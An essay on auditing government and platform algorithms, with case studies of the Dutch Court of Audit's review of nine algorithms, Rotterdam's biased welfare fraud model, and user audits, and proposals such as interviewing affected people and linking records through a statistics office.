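An audit can leave a harm untested even when it falls within the audit's scope. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It describes millions of advertisements, billions of views, and a risk that stayed largely unchanged through four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding. The yearly audit is supposed to check both the assessment and the reduction of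 such risks, but in 2024 the auditor withheld its conclusions on both because the Commission was investigating.

Addictive design is a similar case. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objected in July to endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations. In November it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports. In the 2025 audits, only one service received a negative conclusion on manipulative design, partly because of endless scrolling. At least one auditor therefore thought an audit could address addictive design.

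The law on AI developers covers social harms least. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI leave out emergent social phenomena, while company policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover them only in part. An auditor who took criteria from the two state laws would have no reason to check how many users had become dependent on a chatbot.

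Neither kind of audit would examine what happened to the households in the ten districts. If the benefits agency replaced its own model with one from OpenAI, OpenAI's auditor might confirm that the model was hard to steal and would not help anyone build a weapon. The auditor would not see the records of pointless visits and stopped payments, which the agency would still hold.

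## Who discovers harm to citizens, and what auditors could take from them

The benefits agency holds the records of its pointless visits. An auditor of the company that made the agency's model would never see them, but other people might. People affected by government algorithms have objected to them, and public audit offices, journalists, non-profit groups, regulators and courts have examined how governments use them. Their findings depended heavily on what they could obtain and how they tested it, as two Dutch investigations show.

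### Nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how well the national government carries out its policies, and it reports its findings to parliament. In May 2022 it published a test of nine algorithms as a full report in Dutch, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and a summary in English, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

The Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high chance of careless use, and it wanted a mixture of simple and complex ones. The results therefore do not show how common problems are across the government.

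The Court took its criteria from a framework it had developed the year before, with more than 50 questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. It asked each organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to supply documents. The Court's auditors also interviewed staff and looked at the models. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then invited the organisation to respond, and revised the ratings if it supplied better evidence. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or another measure reduced it. One high remaining risk on a main element was enough to fail the audit.

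| What the algorithm does | Met the framework? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Yes | Clear agreements with the data supplier, and regular monitoring |
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Yes | Good control over access, changes and backups |
| Sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Yes | Good control over access, changes and backups |
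| Assesses applications for housing benefit | No | Weak control over who could open or change the algorithm |
| Assesses applications for pandemic business support | No | The same weakness |
| Assesses applications for state pensions | No | The same weakness |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | No | A supplier ran it, and the agency could not check how it worked |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Outsourced without recorded agreements on who was responsible |
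| Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No checks for bias and no privacy assessment |

Most of the organisations did not check their algorithms for bias. Neither did the Court, so it could say only that it was unable to rule out unfair treatment of some groups. It warned, for example, that the passport software might reject photos of people of certain nationalities more often, but confirming this would have required comparing rejection rates. The audits of the three algorithms that passed have the same limit. For the welfare signals, the Court reported that the organisation managed its algorithm well, but not how many recipients faced a check for no good reason.

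The audit also left out a system with a known harm, because it covered only algorithms in use. The Court had initially selected a model that the tax administration used to pick benefit applications for manual review, but the administration had stopped using it in July 2020. The Dutch data protection authority had already ruled that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The Court mentioned this ruling and added that, without the model, the administration needed more staff to check applications.

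The minister responsible for digitisation asked technology and privacy officers in the departments whether the six algorithms could stay in use. The officers thought the risks were sufficiently controlled for the time being. Several organisations disputed the Court's findings, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying.

A test of controls can leave open whether a system discriminates, as the dispute over the police's crime prediction system shows. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the justice minister noted that the Court could not conclude whether the system discriminated without looking deeper into the algorithm. The minister could have requested that deeper look, but instead asked the police to keep better records of their bias checks. A later answer from the Tweede Kamer (2022) included the objection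 that the Court had judged the police against general privacy law, when a separate law governs police data. In February 2026 an MP asked about a newspaper report that the police had quietly dropped the system (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). The timing does not establish that the audit was the reason.

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) has continued this work. It examines three algorithms a year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), and the contents of its audit of the justice ministry for 2025 list another police algorithm, iTrechter.

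### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. According to a Pulitzer Center article, Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a member of the city's executive said there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs.

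In its April 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*, the city's own audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) warned that the model's results could be biased because it used low literacy, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The office did not measure a disparity. It also could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and recipients had no good way to find out what role the algorithm played in an investigation. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and paused the model later that year.

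Journalists at Lighthouse Reports then measured the disparity. They had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give them full access to a model (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the journalists got access. The city first released the source code and a list of the model's 315 variables, then handed over the model itself after months of negotiation. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead. But the city had accidentally left the data, without names or postcodes, in the files behind the charts.

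The journalists could now run the model. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any difference in scores came from gender. They did the same with other characteristics and with combinations of them.

| Comparison | How much more likely the model was to flag the first group |
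|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

This is strong evidence that the model treated poor Dutch as a warning sign. It does not show whether the city wrongly investigated people with poor Dutch more often than others. The journalists could not calculate false positives for each group because the city also withheld which people in the data had committed fraud. Some of the profiles they created by changing characteristics may also be unlike anyone on welfare in Rotterdam.

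The training data were unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city picked at random. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, yet age affected the score more than anything else.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said it had stopped using the model after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. The model's code included a bias test to check whether particular groups were overrepresented among the highest scorers, but the city never ran it. An auditor who found the test in the code and did not ask for the results could easily have counted it as a working control.

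### Who noticed first

In five cases, including Rotterdam, organisations used software to make or guide decisions about individuals, and outsiders later learned what had gone wrong or might have gone wrong.

| Case | Who first raised the harm or risk | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| HireVue's hiring software | Outside critics | Objections to products that analysed faces or predicted job performance |
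| Australian welfare penalties | The department's staff | Individual records that looked odd |
| Dutch student grants | Officials in private in 2010, and journalists in public in 2023 | In 2010, draft criteria that mostly picked out students with surnames that did not sound Dutch |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The Participation Council, for people on welfare | The city's plans, and the small share of applications that were fraudulent |
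| Rotterdam's welfare model | The city's audit office | Documents, and the model's use of low literacy as a proxy |

In all five cases, the commercial firms arrived later or not at all, and someone else had usually given the client a reason to hire them. Still, ORCAA discovered that HireVue's software set aside more videos from some ethnic groups, PwC found the warnings that Dutch officials had ignored, and Deloitte traced Australia's penalties to rules with no legal basis.

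None of the other routes is complete either. These examples show what each offered:

| Route and example | Access | Independence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit office: nine Dutch algorithms | Documents, staff and models | Chose its own cases | Tested controls | Six failures, but no count of people harmed |
| Journalists: Rotterdam | Code, the model and data released by accident | No tie to the city | Changed characteristics and compared scores | Large disparities, but no false positive rates |
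| Non-profit auditor: student grants | Agency records linked to national statistics | The agency hired it | Compared selection rates | A very large disparity |
| Regulator: student grants | Legal powers to investigate | Separate from the agency | Asked whether the agency could justify the difference | Ruled the selection unlawful |
| Court: the Dutch SyRI fraud system | Evidence and arguments from both sides | Independent of both | Weighed fraud detection against privacy | Rejected the law behind the system |
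| Affected people: Amsterdam | City presentations and their own experience | Spoke for claimants | Argued about rights and proportion | Some variables removed, but the project continued |

A commercial auditor can have better access than most of these people, because a willing client can open its files. The journalists needed two years and a mistake by the city to get data that Rotterdam could have quickly shown an auditor. Auditors could therefore learn a great deal from how these people choose their questions, even where they do not need to copy their ways of getting evidence.

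### Why scandals are a poor measure of audits

The cases above may understate what professional auditors catch. If an auditor finds a harmful rule and the client fixes it before launch, there is no scandal and probably no public report, so newspapers disproportionately cover problems that nobody fixed in time.

Suppose firms audit 100 models, of which 20 would seriously harm people. If the auditors catch 15 and the clients fix them quietly, the other five may become scandals. If the auditors catch only two, journalists may expose five of the remaining 18. The public would see five scandals either way, although the auditors caught 75% of the harmful models in the first case and 10% in the second.

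Openness also affects which systems attract scrutiny. Lighthouse Reports made Rotterdam the centre of its investigation because the city had given it access, not because its system was unusually bad, while a city that refused every request avoided that attention. Braun and colleagues also note that public bodies and companies can be reluctant to commission audits that will be made public, in case the findings damage their reputation.

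The selection problem is not evidence that private audits work, because a confidential report could just as well describe a harm that the client then ignored. The Court of Audit's approach is more informative because the court published passes as well as failures. If it also randomly selected some of the algorithms it audits, readers could estimate how often government systems fail.

### Asking the people whom the system selected

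The journalists interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations in Rotterdam, and the interviews helped determine which combinations of characteristics the team tested. This is fairly direct evidence that interviews can improve an outcome test. Interviews can also show how a score affects someone's life, which the code cannot. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* used documents to prove that some Dutch municipalities were still using a discredited fraud scorecard, and an interview with a benefit recipient to explore what a high score could mean.

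The auditor has to choose the right people to interview. Only 200 of the benefits agency's 10,000 households lost payments, so a random sample of 30 would probably include no more than one of them. If the auditor instead picked 30 of the 700 households where a visit found nothing wrong, eight or nine would have lost payments. At half a day each, including preparation and notes, 30 interviews would take 15 days.

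Privacy rules may prevent the agency from handing over names, but it could send the invitations itself. Some households would not trust a letter from the office that stopped their payments, so a claimants' organisation might get more replies if it sent them instead.

Auditors may interview professionals instead of citizens because professionals are easier to reach. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes this kind of substitution in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a tool since 2016 to score families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. The county said community engagement had been a priority, but the "community" in its documents consisted of service providers, while the families appeared as people whose data the county used. An auditor checking a claim of consultation should ask who attended.

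People who have been investigated usually cannot explain how a model works, but they only need to describe what happened. The auditor can then look for the same thing in the records.

### Reading complaints and appeals together

An agency already has its complaints and appeals, so using them is probably the cheapest of the changes. The evidence for doing so is mostly missed opportunities. Australia's employment department, for example, handled complaints one at a time while flaws in its penalty system persisted for five years.

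Even a small file can be useful. Suppose 12 of the 20 appeals at the benefits agency came from the ten districts, which contain a quarter of all households. If every household were equally likely to appeal, a cluster that large would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Someone with a map could find it in an hour. The cluster would give the auditor a good reason to compare visits by district, though it would not prove that the model was at fault, because a local advice centre might have encouraged people to appeal.

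The auditor should also look at who did not complain. In this example, 180 of the 200 households that lost payments never appealed. Few complaints about Amsterdam's staff mentioned discrimination in their descriptions, and New York's regulator received hardly any complaints about hiring tools. A low number of complaints may mean that people are content, or that they do not know what happened to them.

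Appeals contain details about health, debts and family life. An auditor can read them on the agency's premises with the names removed, and often needs only the date, the district, the reason and the result. Only someone who knows benefits law can judge whether the agency decided an appeal correctly.

### Linking records through a statistics office

The student-grant case is the best evidence for this method, because national statistics revealed a much larger disparity than an earlier comparison by neighbourhood had shown. The method added about three months.

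The agency gives the statistics office a list of people and its decision about each one. The office matches the list to its own records, which show, for example, where people and their parents were born. It then removes the identities and returns only totals, such as how many people in each group received a visit. Neither the auditor nor the agency learns any individual's origin.

Using an intermediary addresses much of the privacy objection, which often prevents auditors from comparing groups at all. Rotterdam refused to give the journalists either the results of past fraud investigations or the share of its recipients with a migration background. An intermediary could have calculated false positive rates for each group and released only those rates.

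Some privacy risk remains when groups are small, so the office may have to combine or withhold some totals. The auditor must know in advance which totals to request, since they cannot search individual records for an unexpected pattern. The method works only for characteristics that the office records. A country without a population register, or a private employer with no legal access to one, would need another source.

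### Publishing the report

Publishing an audit can prompt a quick response. Rotterdam's audit office released its report on 15 April 2021. Two MPs sent questions to the government the next day, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet (beiden GroenLinks)* (2021). On 19 April FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the city council to stop profiling people until it was clear how the city could do so lawfully. They could not have used a confidential report this way. Publication also exposes bad work, as it did with Deloitte's in Australia.

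It does not guarantee a good response. In a later answer from the Tweede Kamer, the government presented the Rotterdam finding largely as a need to record the checks on variables better. That was true but incomplete, since the journalists later found that the variables themselves caused large differences.

Publishing also takes effort. *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), a review for the city of Rotterdam, found that the city's internal register contained 33 uses of algorithms in July 2023, of which the city had published six. Staff were often unsure how to handle freedom of information requests about algorithms. Where documents are available, outsiders can do some of the checking at their own expense. Bagchi used public documents and the national algorithm register to study how the ten largest Dutch cities comply with privacy law.

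Organisations object that a published audit could help people cheat the system or hack into it. This is a good reason to withhold the exact score that triggers an investigation, or an unfixed security flaw, but not the number of pointless visits in each district. Organisations also fear bad publicity, which is harder to deal with. If publication is compulsory but the audit is voluntary, some will avoid the audit, so a law that requires either should probably require both.

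### Letting someone else choose the auditor

The audited organisation could pay for the audit while a regulator or another public body chose the firm. A levy on every organisation that uses high-risk systems could fund the work. The firm would then have less reason to please its client in the hope of another contract, and a company could not replace a strict auditor, as X replaced FTI after FTI's negative findings.

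There is only indirect evidence that this would uncover more harm. The Court of Audit chose its own cases and failed six of nine, though some of the organisations objected. But it had deliberately looked for risky systems, so its failure rate is weak evidence about the effect of independence. The non-profit that measured the disparity in student grants was working for the agency responsible, which suggests that auditors paid by the client can still produce unwelcome findings if they have the right data and are willing to report them.

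Independence also does not determine what an auditor tests. The Court of Audit was highly independent and still tested mainly controls. A public body that appoints auditors would have to specify the outcome tests as well.

The costs include the levy and the staff to run it. Companies would worry about giving trade secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, though confidentiality rules could cover this. A shortage of expertise may be the bigger problem, because few firms can examine a trained model, and the best-qualified one may already advise the client. An appointing body would sometimes have to choose between a firm with a conflict of interest and one with less experience.

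### Audits by users

In a user audit, a system's users test it and report what they find. Much of the recent research is about AI that anyone can try, such as image generators and chatbots.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harms in the images Stable Diffusion makes from written descriptions. The students could compare two sets of images side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality. The students submitted 164 reports, and ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results found them useful.

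The reports covered a narrow range. More than two thirds of the tags for affected groups were about race or gender. The researchers also asked 84 paid reviewers whether they understood why each report described a harm. They usually did, but most reviewers did not understand a few reports that the whole research team understood. The researchers suspect that some of these reports came from students in minority groups with few members among the reviewers. Auditors who filter reports by majority vote could therefore discard the harms that a user audit is meant to find.

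In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant fail. With help from AI agents, they tried a wider range of approaches and succeeded in 14% of attempts, compared with 4% on their own. But they often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with few changes, which weakens the case for asking users to do this.

Users can also help design an audit. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with teachers in Hawai'i on tools for auditing AI, and cites several studies in which users found problems that experts had missed. Uber drivers helped set the questions for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of the company's pay and pricing. The researchers based their measures on the drivers' concerns rather than starting from standard definitions of fairness.

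That study relied on records that drivers had requested from Uber under data protection law. The researchers warn that one person's records may not reveal a pattern across a group, and that the company decides what to record and how to organise it. Collecting the data independently is hard work. *FairFare* (2025) describes 18 months of collaboration with a drivers' union in Colorado on a tool for pooling trip data. The FairFare researchers considered it too laborious and potentially dangerous to have drivers photograph each job offer on their screens, because drivers would have had only 15 to 30 seconds to do so, often while driving.

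Welfare claimants face a further obstacle because they cannot change one detail of their life and ask the agency for a new score, whereas anyone can ask an image generator for another picture. They may not even know that a score exists. The drivers' approach suits them better. A claimants' organisation could ask its members to request their own files, then pool the dates of visits, the reasons given and the payments lost. Members would have to trust the organisation with sensitive information, and they would not be typical of everyone on benefits. An auditor with access to the agency's full records could then check whether any pattern the organisation found also held for other claimants.
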